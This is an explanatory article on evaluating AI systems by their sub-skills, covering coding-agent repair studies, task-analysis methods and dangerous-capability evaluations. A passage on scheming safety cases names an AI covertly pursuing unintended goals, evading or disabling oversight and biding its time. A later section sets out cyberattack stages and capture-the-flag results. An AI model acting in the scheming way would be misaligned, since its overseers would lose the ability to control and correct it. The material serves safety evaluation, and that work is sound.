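# Testing AI capabilities by their component sub-skills

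## What it means to test a capability by its parts

Testing a capability by its parts means working out which abilities a complex task depends on and then testing each one separately. Teachers do this routinely. A pupil who gets long division wrong may be unable to subtract, or may not know the times tables, and a few short exercises will show which. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) do it for the same reason, and also because they can't let a system attempt some of the tasks that worry them most.

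A *capability* is what a system can do across a class of tasks when its users prompt and equip it properly. It is broader than a task, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes as a particular specification of a problem, usually a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions. The *whole task* is the task of interest, attempted from start to finish. A *sub-skill* is an ability that the whole task draws on, perhaps at several points, and that evaluators can test separately.

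### An example: repairing unfamiliar software

Checkmk is a program that monitors computer networks. When it has no direct information about a connection, it should look at traffic counters and report the connection as "up" or "unknown". While reorganising the code, a programmer changed how it records missing information, from Python's marker for "no value" to an empty list. A later check treated the empty list as real information, so Checkmk began to report such connections as down. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives this case as an example of the faults it collects. The repair is a tiny change that restores the old marker.

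Suppose someone gives the fault to a coding agent, a language model that can issue commands, see the results and decide what to do next. The model works inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and the means to act. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes a simple agent that writes a test to reproduce the reported fault, edits the code, re-runs the test, sometimes tries further cases, and submits. Each stage in this sequence is a *step*.

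*Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) names several sub-skills that software work in general requires, including exploring a repository (the collection of files that make up a project), understanding code, running programs and diagnosing defects. Repair also requires the ability to write a test and to work out what the person reporting the fault wants but has not written down. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a complaint that OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning data, stripped spaces from tab-separated files on import. A correct repair had to leave comma-separated files alone, which the complaint left implicit.

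Set against the steps, with the search for the faulty code as a step of its own, the sub-skills overlap:

| Step | Sub-skills it draws on |
|---|---|
| Write a test that reproduces the fault | Working out the intended behaviour; running the program; writing tests |
| Find the faulty code | Exploring the repository; understanding code; diagnosing defects |
| Edit the code | Working out the intended behaviour; understanding code; writing code |
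| Re-run the test and try further cases | Running the program; writing tests |

A step is a place in a sequence, whereas a sub-skill is an ability that several steps may use. *RepoLaunch* (2026) analyzed failed runs and found that when agents failed to reproduce the problem or validate the fix on Linux, it was mostly because they did not know how to run the repository's code. Counting these failures by step would record one missing sub-skill as two weaknesses.

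A *prerequisite* is a sub-skill that a system must have to perform the higher skill by the route under study. The definition specifies the route because a system may be able to perform the higher skill another way. For example, an agent can begin a program repair by writing a test that reproduces the fault, but *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) notes that agents without a fixed workflow may produce a repair without ever trying to reproduce the fault. An agent that cannot write such tests lacks one route to a repair but may still have others.

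### What a single pass or fail leaves out

A test consists of *items*, which are individually scored questions or problems. In a test of software repair, each fault is an item. Under the usual rule, the agent passes an item if its change makes the code's failing tests succeed and breaks nothing that worked before.

Zhou and colleagues ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in two commercial harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, on 163 repairs and small additions to existing software. It solved similar shares of the tasks, 40.5% in Codex and 39.3% in Claude Code, but failed in different ways. Of all runs in Claude Code, 40.5% went wrong at the requirements stage and 7.4% in writing or checking the code. In Codex, the figures were 26.4% and 23.9%. Another language model assigned these labels, and it agreed with human judges on 46 of 50 sampled runs. It labeled each failure by the earliest stage that went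 wrong, so a run that misread the request and would also have gotten the code wrong counts only as a misreading. The 7.4% is therefore not a clean measure of how well the model writes code in Claude Code.

Different models also fail in different places. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the files and functions that agents opened and edited with those in a known correct repair. Not finding the relevant files accounted for 6.7% of GPT-5's failures and 41.1% of those by Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model. The Qwen3-8B figure excludes runs that ended too early to analyse, which were more common among the weaker models.

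A pass can also hide a weakness. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which studies agents on visual software such as games, reports that agents left gaps in checking their own work in 82 of 84 sampled failures and 36 of 41 sampled successes. Most of the agents that passed had checked little beyond the one interaction they repaired.

The alternative is to score the sub-skills separately. Shi, Zeng and colleagues took 83 faults and set three independent tasks on each: locate the faulty lines, repair the fault, and write a test that exposes it. They supplied a description of the symptom for the repair task and of the correct behaviour for the test-writing task, so that an agent would not fail just because it hadn't found the problem itself. In Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 41 faults (49.4%) and Qwen3.8-27B repaired 43 (51.8%), a difference too small to be meaningful with one attempt per fault. On test writing,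 Luna succeeded on 38 faults (45.8%) and Qwen on 63 (75.9%). Comparing the models on repair alone would have missed this difference, the largest between them.

Another method is to hand the agent one missing piece and see how much it helps. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, did this with GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair problems from public Python projects:

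| What the agent received besides the fault report | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% |
| The exact location of the fault | 76.2% |
| The cause of the fault | 77.8% |
| Both | 80.0% |

Knowing the location helped only a little, probably because the agent was already good at finding it: unaided, it opened a file that needed changing in 99.0% of runs. Locating the fault was not the *bottleneck*, the step or sub-skill that most limits success on the whole task. But the bottleneck depends on the tasks as well as the system. When Shi, Yang and Chen removed clues about location from the reports, the unaided score fell to 68.4% and the benefit of supplying both pieces rose from 6.6 to 13.0 percentage points. The study ran each problem only once per condition, so the small differences between rows are somewhat uncertain. A model that had seen the correct repair wrote the descriptions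 of causes, and some hints about the fix may have slipped in even though its instructions ruled them out.

### Why a score is not yet a capability

Each of these percentages is a score that one system obtained on one set of items under one set of conditions, not a capability. The conditions matter a good deal. On the same 83 faults, Qwen3.8-27B repaired 32.5% in Mini-SWE-Agent, a bare harness that offers the model little beyond a command line, and 51.8% in Claude Code. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) traces such effects to particular components of the harness, including the tools it provides and its policy for how much earlier work to keep in the model's context.

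*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, attempts and training that evaluators use to get a system's best performance. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) recommends a state-of-the-art harness, repeated rounds of finding and correcting the system's mistakes, and training on correct examples where possible. More effort does not improve every sub-skill equally. When Shi, Zeng and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol from low to high, its average repair rate rose from 59.0% to 67.1%, but its score for locating the faulty lines fell from 33.7% to 31.9%.

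A system can look less able than it is because of weak elicitation, or more able because of *contamination*, the presence of test items or near copies of them in its training data. Contamination is a risk in tests of software repair because the faults and their fixes are often in public repositories. Shi, Yang and Chen warn that both of their main benchmarks may overlap with the models' training data. To guard against a related leak, Fan and colleagues withheld web search so that an agent could not look up the published fix during the test.

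### Reasons for testing the parts

Evaluators can run the whole task when they test software repair, but for other capabilities they often cannot. It would be illegal to let an agent try to break into a hospital's network, and nobody should let one try to make a pathogen. Other tasks are merely impractical to run in full. Balesni and colleagues point out that realistic tests are hard and slow to build when they involve people, large systems or long stretches of time.

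Evaluators then use a *proxy task*, a safe and scorable task that stands in for the real-world capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as measuring a system on one or more proxy tasks that should give strong evidence of how close the system is to a threshold for severe harm. These tasks range from multiple-choice questions to trials in which people attempt a difficult task with the system's help. A proxy task may imitate the whole harmful task on a small scale, such as breaking into a practice network, or it may test a single sub-skill, in which case it need not resemble the harmful task at all.

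Testing the parts can also give early warning of a capability. While a task is too hard for every existing system, they all score zero, so the scores don't show which systems are closer to succeeding. Suppose three successive models repair none of a set of very hard faults, but the share of faults they can locate rises from a tenth to a half to nearly all. An evaluator who measured only repairs would see no progress and would be surprised when the repairs began to succeed. For tasks on which current models score zero, Balesni and colleagues similarly suggest breaking the task into smaller steps and estimating the chance of success from those.

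Testing sub-skills also helps diagnose failures, even when the whole task is safe and cheap to run. Knowing that an agent misreads requests helps a developer improve it far more than knowing that it solves 39.3% of problems. Safety evaluators can use the same results to judge how far a system is from doing harm. A system that lacks only the ability to run unfamiliar code might gain it within weeks from a better harness, while one that understands nothing it reads is probably much further off.

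### The four-step procedure

Balesni and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation company Apollo Research, were writing about *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They wanted to know when a developer could make an inability argument, an argument that a system is safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing even with no safeguards (the assumptions this needs are a separate matter). Such arguments usually rest on tests of capability, and most tests of dangerous capabilities, in their view, follow four steps:

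1. Draw the *capability graph*, a diagram of capabilities in which arrows show which ones depend on or influence which. The arrows never lead round in a circle. For software repair, "repair the fault" would stand at the top, with diagnosis, running the program and the rest beneath it.
2. Define tasks that measure the capabilities in the graph. One task may measure several of them.
3. Run the tasks, and turn each result into a probability that the system can solve that task.
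4. Combine these into one probability that the system has the capability at the top.

Their graph for scheming would include, as a prerequisite, a system's ability to realise that someone with opposing goals has influence over it, and to respond by biding its time, evading or disabling oversight, or trying to change the other party's goals. They argue that without this ability, none of the harmful behaviours of a scheming system can follow.

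*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach. One of its tasks asks an agent to build the tallest possible tower from two toy blocks, using an instrument that gives noisy readings of their heights. The evaluators measure height estimation separately. They use such results to predict how well the agent would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities, then compare that prediction with its actual performance.

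Balesni and colleagues remark that evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities. When the graph exists only in the evaluators' heads, an outside reader cannot point to a capability that is missing from it, or ask why success on two tasks should count for more than failure on a third.

An evaluator who writes everything down still has to determine which parts the whole task needs, which of them the system lacks, and whether the system passes a part by applying a general rule.

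A plausible list of parts can leave out something important. Kim and colleagues divided repair into searching, reading and editing. In two of the three harnesses they studied, they found that 60 to 69% of the stronger models' failures came from runs that had reached and edited the right functions. Their list did not include leaving a correct repair alone, and in five runs the agent produced a patch identical to the known correct one and later destroyed it.

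Finding the missing sub-skill is hard because most test items require several at once. An agent that fails to repair Checkmk may have misunderstood the report, been unable to start the program, or misjudged the effect of an empty list, and the failure alone does not show which.

A pass is also ambiguous. An agent might put back Checkmk's old marker because it traced the empty list to the check that mishandled it, or because the published repair was in its training data. It gets the same score on the original fault either way. In the first case it has applied a *general rule*, a procedure that gives correct answers across a class of cases, including new ones. In the second it has reproduced a *memorised output*, which will fail on a new case.

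## Finding prerequisite sub-skills by task analysis

*Task analysis* is a systematic way of breaking a task into its steps, decisions and required sub-skills. Most of its methods come from people who trained others, such as teachers of arithmetic and instructors of plant operators. An evaluator can use the same methods to draft a capability graph. Each arrow in the draft is a claim that one skill depends on another, and that claim may be wrong.

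### Learning hierarchies

In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Robert Gagné was studying a self-teaching course on number series, in which learners had to construct a formula for the sum of a series. The course worked much better for some learners than for others. Gagné recalls in *Learning Hierarchies* (1968) that he suspected the course required skills it did not teach, although he could have attributed the differences to intelligence.

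To find them, he asked what a person would already have to know how to do to learn the final task from verbal instructions alone. He then asked the same question about each answer. This gave him nine sub-skills in a definite order, an arrangement he called a *learning hierarchy*.

The question is strict because instructions alone must be enough. Many skills might help someone learn a task a little faster, but Gagné wanted only those that, once learned, remove the need for further practice.

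The learners had to work from a table of numbers, so the sub-skills he identified included finding a number by the letters of its row and column, filling in the missing number in an equation, and picking out numbers that lay along certain lines in the table. These have little to do with number series as a topic, so a list of what a lesson on number series covers would probably have missed all of them.

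Gagné then tested seven learners on every sub-skill. Two had all nine but could not do the final task, two lacked two sub-skills, one lacked three and two lacked four. He had each learner taught the missing sub-skills, then gave directions for the final task but no practice on it. Six of the seven then constructed formulas for four series they hadn't seen before. The sample was small, though, and he mentions no comparison group that heard the directions without the teaching, so some of the learners might have succeeded without it.

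Gagné later helped one of his students draw up a hierarchy for teaching fourth graders to forecast the weather from a chart. The entries looked plausible, but the children learned little from lessons based on them. Gagné concluded that the entries described what a forecaster knows and left out what a forecaster does, such as reviewing systematically how each factor affects an air mass. A capability graph for an AI system can contain the same mistake. An entry such as "knows Python" is hard to test as it stands, whereas "predicts what this function returns when given an empty list" is nearly a test item.

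In the Checkmk example, an agent must be able to follow a value from one function to another to make the repair from instructions alone. This requires predicting how each check along the way treats the value, including a check that lets an empty list through because it tests only for Python's "no value" marker. The analysis can stop there if every system under test can already read a single line of Python.

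### Goals, operations and plans

John Annett and Keith Duncan published *hierarchical task analysis* in 1967. Industrial trainers at the time relied on time-and-motion studies, in which an observer timed a worker's movements. That suited repetitive work, but it revealed little about somebody who watches a chemical plant and occasionally has to decide what to do. Annett and Duncan therefore described tasks by their goals. The analyst proceeds as follows:

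1. State the goal of the whole task and how to tell when someone has reached it.
2. Divide the task into *operations*, each with a goal of its own.
3. Write a *plan*, which gives the order of the operations and the conditions for doing each one.
4. Decide for each operation whether to divide it again, and if so repeat the procedure on it.

For a software repair, the operations might be reproducing the fault, finding its cause, editing the code and checking the result. The plan would be to do them in that order, go back to finding the cause if the check fails, and stop if it succeeds. Reproducing the fault divides further into installing what the program needs, starting it, and writing a test that fails.

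An analyst could keep dividing a task until the list included individual key presses. Annett and Duncan's stopping rule is to estimate the probability that the person will fail at an operation and multiply it by how serious that failure would be. If the product is acceptably small, the analyst leaves the operation whole. For example, if an agent fails to open a file once in a thousand attempts and then tries again, the analyst has no reason to divide file-opening further. But agents often misread the intended behaviour, which can waste the whole run, so an analyst should divide the operation of working it out into smaller steps.

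The plan needs testing as well as the operations. In Kim and colleagues' study, the agents that destroyed their own correct repairs could search, read and edit, but failed to stop once the work was done. An evaluator who tested only those operations would miss this failure.

Hierarchical task analysis takes time and skill, and it produces a list of actions rather than abilities. To identify the abilities, an evaluator can ask Gagné's question about each operation at the bottom of the hierarchy and merge the answers that recur, such as running the program.

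### Decisions that experts no longer notice

Both methods depend on somebody who can describe the task. But experts leave out many of their decisions when they explain what they do, because long practice has made those decisions automatic. *Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview methods for recovering such decisions.

The interviewer first learns enough about the subject to follow a technical account. Each expert then describes how to do the task, often using a real case. The interviewer goes back over the account, asking what the expert noticed at each point, what else they could have done, and what would have changed their mind. The interviewer then compares the accounts of several experts, writes out one procedure with its decisions and the cues for each, and has the experts correct it.

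In a 2014 study, Sullivan and colleagues measured how much expert surgeons omitted when teaching an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck. They compared three surgeons' lessons with a fuller list of steps compiled from structured interviews. On average, the surgeons left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the steps about clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. In the interviews, the surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% when prompted. Three surgeons and one operation are too few to establish a general rate, but even with prompting a single expert missed about a third of the list, which is a good reason to interview several.

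If an evaluator builds a capability graph from one expert's account and the expert has left out a decision, a system could pass a test of every listed sub-skill but fail the whole task. The evaluator would not know why.

OECD's *Tasks and tests for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics* discusses GOMS, a method that breaks human performance down into goals, elementary operators, methods and rules for choosing between methods. GOMS predicts performance very well on some tasks, particularly well-practised procedures, but not on tasks that require higher-order reasoning. The OECD chapter therefore recommends using it alongside expert judgements of difficulty.

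### AND and OR gates

A list of parts does not show whether the task requires all of them. Safety engineers record this in a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down through the conditions that could cause it. Conditions joined by an *AND gate* must all hold for the event above them to happen, so one missing condition prevents it. If they are joined by an *OR gate*, any one of them is enough.

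The same gates work when the event at the top is a success. A simple tree for the Checkmk repair could read:

- **Repair the fault** = find the right change AND edit the file.
- **Find the right change** = watch the value while the program runs OR trace the value by reading the code.

An agent must be able to edit files to make the repair. It can find the change either by running the program or by reading the code to trace the value, so it will miss the change only if both methods fail.

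This tree omits another way to repair the fault. An agent could look through the project's version history, find the reorganisation that caused the fault and undo the relevant line, without needing to understand why an empty list caused trouble. An evaluator who left this route out might test an agent on tracing values, see it fail, and wrongly conclude that it could not repair the fault.

An evaluator who forgets a required part under an AND gate overestimates how close a system is to the capability, while one who forgets a route under an OR gate underestimates it. For a dangerous capability, forgetting a route is usually the worse mistake, because it makes an unsafe system look safe.

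In this tree, running the program is a prerequisite only for the route that involves watching the value at run time. It would be a prerequisite for the repair itself if every route required it.

### Testing a proposed prerequisite

Suppose an evaluator believes that a lower skill is a prerequisite for a higher one and tests 200 learners on both:

| | Passed the higher skill | Failed the higher skill |
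|---|---|---|
| **Passed the lower skill** | 90 | 60 |
| **Failed the lower skill** | 4 | 46 |

The four learners who passed only the higher skill count against the claim that the lower skill is a prerequisite. The 60 who passed only the lower skill do not, because a prerequisite is necessary for the higher skill but need not be sufficient. These learners may lack something else that the higher skill requires.

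Four learners passed the higher skill but failed the lower one, far fewer than expected by chance. Of the 200 learners, 94 passed the higher skill and 50 failed the lower one. If the two skills were unrelated, about 94 × 50 / 200 = 23.5 learners would have passed the higher and failed the lower. Of the learners who had the lower skill, 60% passed the higher one (90 of 150), compared with 8% of those who lacked it (4 of 50).

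Four exceptions may just be measurement errors. If the test of the lower skill wrongly fails one in twenty learners who have that skill, it would produce four or five false exceptions among 94 learners who have both skills. A learner may also have guessed or remembered the answer to the higher task.

Now suppose that as many learners passed each test as before, but 24 learners passed only the higher skill. Then 70 passed both, 80 passed only the lower skill and 26 passed neither. Learners without the lower skill would succeed on the higher one 48% of the time (24 of 50), and learners with it 47% of the time (70 of 150), so the supposed prerequisite would make almost no difference. If the number passing only the higher skill were in between, say 12, the evaluator should retest those 12 learners with new items on both skills. If the pattern persists, they probably have another route to the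 higher skill, and the graph needs an OR gate.

A small number of exceptions is weaker evidence for a proposed order of sub-skills than it seems. Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, used Gagné's method to order the sub-skills of whole-number addition, then tested 111 children on the items in that order and in a random one. Both orders passed on a measure of transfer between neighbouring items, so they concluded that the measure was not sufficient to establish an order.

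A measure that counts only exceptions to a proposed order can mislead. Suppose that of 100 pupils, 80 pass both of two items, 12 pass neither, four pass only the first and four pass only the second. Treating either item as the prerequisite leaves just four exceptions, so the data support neither order over the other. In the table of 200 learners, by contrast, the proposed order leaves four exceptions and the reverse order leaves 60.

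Enough people also have to be able to perform the higher skill. *An approach to preschool task design* reports a study that tested 56 children on counting at three levels, called formal, reasonable and functional. Of these, 24 passed the formal level, six the reasonable level and one the functional level. The pass rates fall in the expected order, but since only one child passed the functional level, there could be at most one exception to the claim that it depends on the others, which makes the study a weak test of that claim.

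A lopsided table can arise even if neither skill depends on the other. Able learners tend to pass both tests and weak learners to fail both, and if one test is harder, few people will pass it and fail the easier one. The same doubt applies to some of Gagné's own evidence. In a study of adding positive and negative numbers, 73% of learners who had acquired a sub-skill went on to acquire the skill above it, compared with 9% of those who had not. But the learners who acquired the sub-skill may have been better at mathematics in general.

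A stronger test is to teach the lower skill to people who lack it and see whether they can then learn the higher one. A comparison group should spend the same amount of time on something else. Gagné recommended testing transfer between two neighbouring levels at a time, because the learners who succeed at one level are no longer a random group when they start the next. He also expected some proposed orders of skills to fail. He reports that in 1966 Cox and Graham found their original order for an arithmetic task was wrong, rearranged it, and confirmed the new one.

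### An ordered test with six levels

The Assessment of Basic Learning Abilities shows how much, and how little, a well-supported order can establish. Kerr, Meyerson and Flora developed it in 1977 to find out which simple tasks people with developmental disabilities can readily learn. The tester uses a yellow can, a red box and a few small objects:

| Level | What the person must learn to do |
|---|---|
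| 1 | Put a piece of foam in a bucket after the tester does so |
| 2 | Put the foam in the container on the left; the containers stay in place |
| 3 | Put the foam in the yellow can; the containers change places at random |
| 4 | Put a yellow cylinder in the yellow can and a red cube in the red box; the containers change places |
| 5 | Put the foam in whichever container the tester names; the containers stay in place |
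| 6 | The same as level 5, but the containers change places |

At each level, the tester demonstrates the correct response, guides the person through it once and then lets them try alone. The person passes the level after eight correct responses in a row and fails it after eight errors in total.

*Extending the Hierarchy of the Assessment of Basic Learning Abilities* (Seniuk, Greenwald and colleagues, 2011) reports that 111 of the 117 people Kerr and colleagues tested fitted the assessment's order of levels, passing every level up to some point and none beyond it. *Computerized Assessment of Basic Learning Abilities* (Karr, 2011) likewise reports that a person who fails one level can almost never pass a higher one. The order also has some support from a 1977 teaching study by Meyerson, cited by Seniuk and colleagues, in which people needed between 100 and 900 practice trials on a failed level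 before they could pass any higher one.

The order is less informative between levels 5 and 6. Level 6 adds a demand, since the person has to follow the tester's words while the containers move, but of 197 people who passed level 5 in six studies, all but eight also passed level 6. Spevack, in *Standard prompting and reinforcement versus a multiple-component strategy*, notes that this makes level 5 less useful for understanding what people can do. An extra sub-skill in a task analysis doesn't necessarily make the task noticeably harder for the people tested.

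Seniuk and colleagues tried to place a new task in the series. The person had to put a cylinder in the right-hand can if there was a yellow dot on the table and in the left-hand can if there was not. They suspected it might belong below level 4, because two men who could not name things had learned a task of this kind in an earlier study. But all four participants at levels 3 and 4 failed it, as did three of the six at level 6. None of those who failed learned it later, even with as many as 840 trials. The new task therefore seems to be harder than level 6, although ten participants are too few to settle its place.

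None of this shows that the lower levels are components of the higher ones. For example, matching a cylinder to a can at level 4 is not obviously part of responding to a spoken name at level 5. The levels may be ordered mainly by difficulty. That is enough for choosing suitable activities for a client, but not for drawing a capability graph.

The names of the levels raise a further problem. In *A Critical Analysis of Conventional Descriptions of Levels Employed in the Assessment*, Stewart, McElwee and Ming (2010) acknowledge that the test has a good record of predicting which educational and vocational activities people can manage, but criticize the usual descriptions of its levels. Level 1, for example, is commonly called imitation. But the tester always makes the same movement with the same foam and bucket, and rewards the person for repeating it. Somebody could pass by learning that foam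 goes in the bucket, without being able to copy other people's actions in general. To test imitation, the tester would have to demonstrate new actions and see whether the person copied those too.

### Why human prerequisites may not hold for AI systems

Some dependencies follow from the task itself. For example, no agent can repair a file without a way to change it. Other dependencies reflect how people learn and think. Pupils learn subtraction before long division because the usual written method involves repeated subtraction, but a language model with a calculator can produce the quotient without subtracting.

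Gagné was cautious about this even for people. He wrote that a learner may skip a sub-skill, bring in an ability from a different field, or combine skills in an unusual way. He thought a hierarchy represents the most probable route for a whole group of learners when all we know about them is which relevant skills they start with. That expectation came from experience with human learners, and an evaluator has no such experience with a new kind of AI system.

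The OECD chapter, which grew out of a 2020 expert meeting, makes the similar point that people and machines have different strengths and can rarely be compared on equal terms. Speakers at the meeting considered remembering facts easier for computers and common-sense reasoning easier for people. That division is dated, but the order in which people find tasks difficult is still a poor guide to the order for AI systems. A text-only language model can follow written instructions far more complicated than those at level 6, yet it cannot copy someone putting foam in a bucket.

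In a less contrived case, software repair, Shi, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort did far better at repairing faults (67.1%) than at locating them (31.9%), even though finding the faulty lines seems like a prerequisite for repairing them. If both figures were shares of the same faults, the system would have repaired at least 35% of all the faults after failing to locate them.

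An agent may pass the repair test and fail the location test even if it needs to know where a fault is to repair it. The repair task's description of the symptom may have made the fault easier to find, in which case both tests need to give the same information. The location test may also have been too strict, since a programmer can often correct a fault by changing a different line from the one in the published repair. A more lenient scoring rule would correct this. Or the agent may have found the right place only by trying out changes, in which case the graph needs another route.

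Evaluators can use the same kind of table to check a human task analysis against AI systems, but they rarely have 200 independent systems. Many models share training data or are built from one another, so an exception in one may reappear in related models. An evaluator can instead give one system 200 tasks and record whether it passed the lower and higher parts of each. The results show whether the system located the same faults it repaired, but not whether a system that cannot locate faults could repair any. Easy tasks will also tend to produce passes on both parts.

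Evaluators can also intervene on software in ways that are difficult with people, either by supplying the result of a sub-skill, as Shi, Yang and Chen did, or by taking an ability away. For example, they can change the harness so that an agent can't run the program it is repairing. If the agent still repairs as many faults, running the program was not a prerequisite for those repairs. If its success rate falls but stays above zero, the agent must have made some repairs another way, and the evaluator can read the records of those runs to find out how.

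## From a harmful outcome to a list of testable capabilities

Someone analysing software repair can watch programmers at work and let an agent attempt the whole job. With a dangerous capability, the evaluator starts from an outcome that nobody should bring about and works backwards to the abilities it would take. The work usually has four parts:

1. Name the harmful outcome, the actor who would cause it, the target and the route.
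2. List the stages of that route.
3. Find the bottlenecks among the stages.
4. Write proxy tasks for the bottlenecks and test the system on them.

"Could this model help with hacking?" is too vague to test. A more testable question is "Could it help a small criminal gang lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom, starting with an email to staff?" The actor matters because the gang may already include somebody who writes malicious software, in which case a model that also writes it would add little.

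*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) recommends recording additional details, including what the model adds to the tools the actor already has, which human interventions and physical obstacles remain, and whether the ability would also help defenders.

### Google DeepMind's cyber framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) works through all four parts for cyberattacks. It takes its stages from the *cyberattack chain*, a model by the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides a typical attack into seven stages, from studying the target to stealing or destroying something.

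To choose the routes, they analysed more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Many of their examples are mundane. Attackers looked up published vulnerabilities, invented company profiles and made fraudulent business emails more persuasive. Rodriguez and colleagues combined these records with reports of past incidents and picked types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. They ended up with seven:

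- **Phishing:** tricking people into opening a malicious message or giving away a password.
- **Malware:** malicious software, including ransomware.
- **Denial of service:** flooding a service with traffic until it stops working.
- **Man-in-the-middle:** secretly intercepting communication between two parties.
- **SQL injection:** slipping database commands into a website's input fields.
- **Zero-day attack:** using a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about.
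- **Cross-site scripting:** planting code in a web page so that it runs in visitors' browsers.

The types overlap. For example, the framework lists the 2024 ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot under phishing. The 12,000 instances are also limited as evidence because they include only attempts that Google could see. They show what attackers ask AI for, but give much less information about whether the answers helped.

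### Bottlenecks in thirteen attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues drew up a first list of bottlenecks from the security firm Mandiant's detailed reconstructions of attacks. For phishing, they listed gathering information about the target, making the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it.

Rodriguez and colleagues then checked the list by surveying ten offensive security experts at Google. The survey covered 13 very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money a cyber specialist of median skill at Google, working without AI, would need to repeat each stage. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the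 total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious code or message | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to gain access | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
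| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from afar | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |

"Bottleneck" has a looser meaning here than usual, because it refers to expense and one attack can have several. If an attack's cost were spread evenly over the seven stages, each would account for 14% and count as a bottleneck. The averages are also sensitive to outliers. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11.0%.

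Still, the shares roughly show where AI could save an attacker the most. If a stage accounts for a share *s* of the total cost and AI cuts that stage's cost by a fraction *r*, the total falls by a fraction *s* × *r*. Halving the cost of weaponization would save about 18% of the total, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%. Even if weaponization were free, the attacker would still pay 64% of the original cost, and another stage would become the most expensive.

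That arithmetic works for an attacker who can already carry out every stage and wants to do it faster. It fails for an attacker who can't write malicious software at all, because help with that one stage might make an attack possible, regardless of how much of an expert's working time the stage takes.

The estimates also describe human work, and a stage that costs a person weeks of patient searching may be cheap for an AI system.

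### Fifty unpublished challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues took their 50 test challenges from a private library belonging to the company Pattern Labs. The challenges were unpublished, which lowers the risk of contamination. Each was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the system has to find hidden text that it can reach only by completing the task. Some challenges involved breaking into a single service, some involved staying undetected, and others used simulated networks.

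The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, had 30 turns per challenge and could issue one command per turn. The results date from early 2025.

| Difficulty | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Strawman (a check that the model follows basic instructions) | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |
| All | 11 of 50 |

Rodriguez and colleagues also grouped the results by skill. Gemini succeeded on 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection and attribution, 30% of those about developing malware, 11.11% of those about gathering information and 6.25% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. If each challenge counted towards just one skill, the only whole numbers that fit these percentages and the total are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. The two lowest percentages would then each come from a single success, so the difference between them would not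 be meaningful.

The 40% figure is more interesting, because Rodriguez and colleagues argue that other cyber evaluations neglect evasion. But it comes from six successes out of about fifteen, so it is mainly a reason to write more tests of evasion. The groups of challenges may also have differed in difficulty. Gemini often failed by giving a command the wrong options or inventing parameters. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did better at evasion because those challenges depended less on long sequences of exact commands. If they are right, the skill scores partly measure how accurately Gemini writes commands.

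The framework is eventually meant to produce a "cost differential score", an estimate of how much cheaper a model makes an attack. A solve rate doesn't translate directly into such a score. A model that solves one challenge in five could still save an attacker a lot of money if attempts are cheap and failures do the attacker no harm. If each failure alerts the defenders, even a model that solves four in five might save little. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

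Models have improved a great deal since then. Because the 50 challenges are private, outsiders have to judge the change from other tests. Developers report many of these in *system cards*, documents they publish alongside a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card of June 2026 reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, reports that it matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model level with or ahead of Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test it covers, though Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

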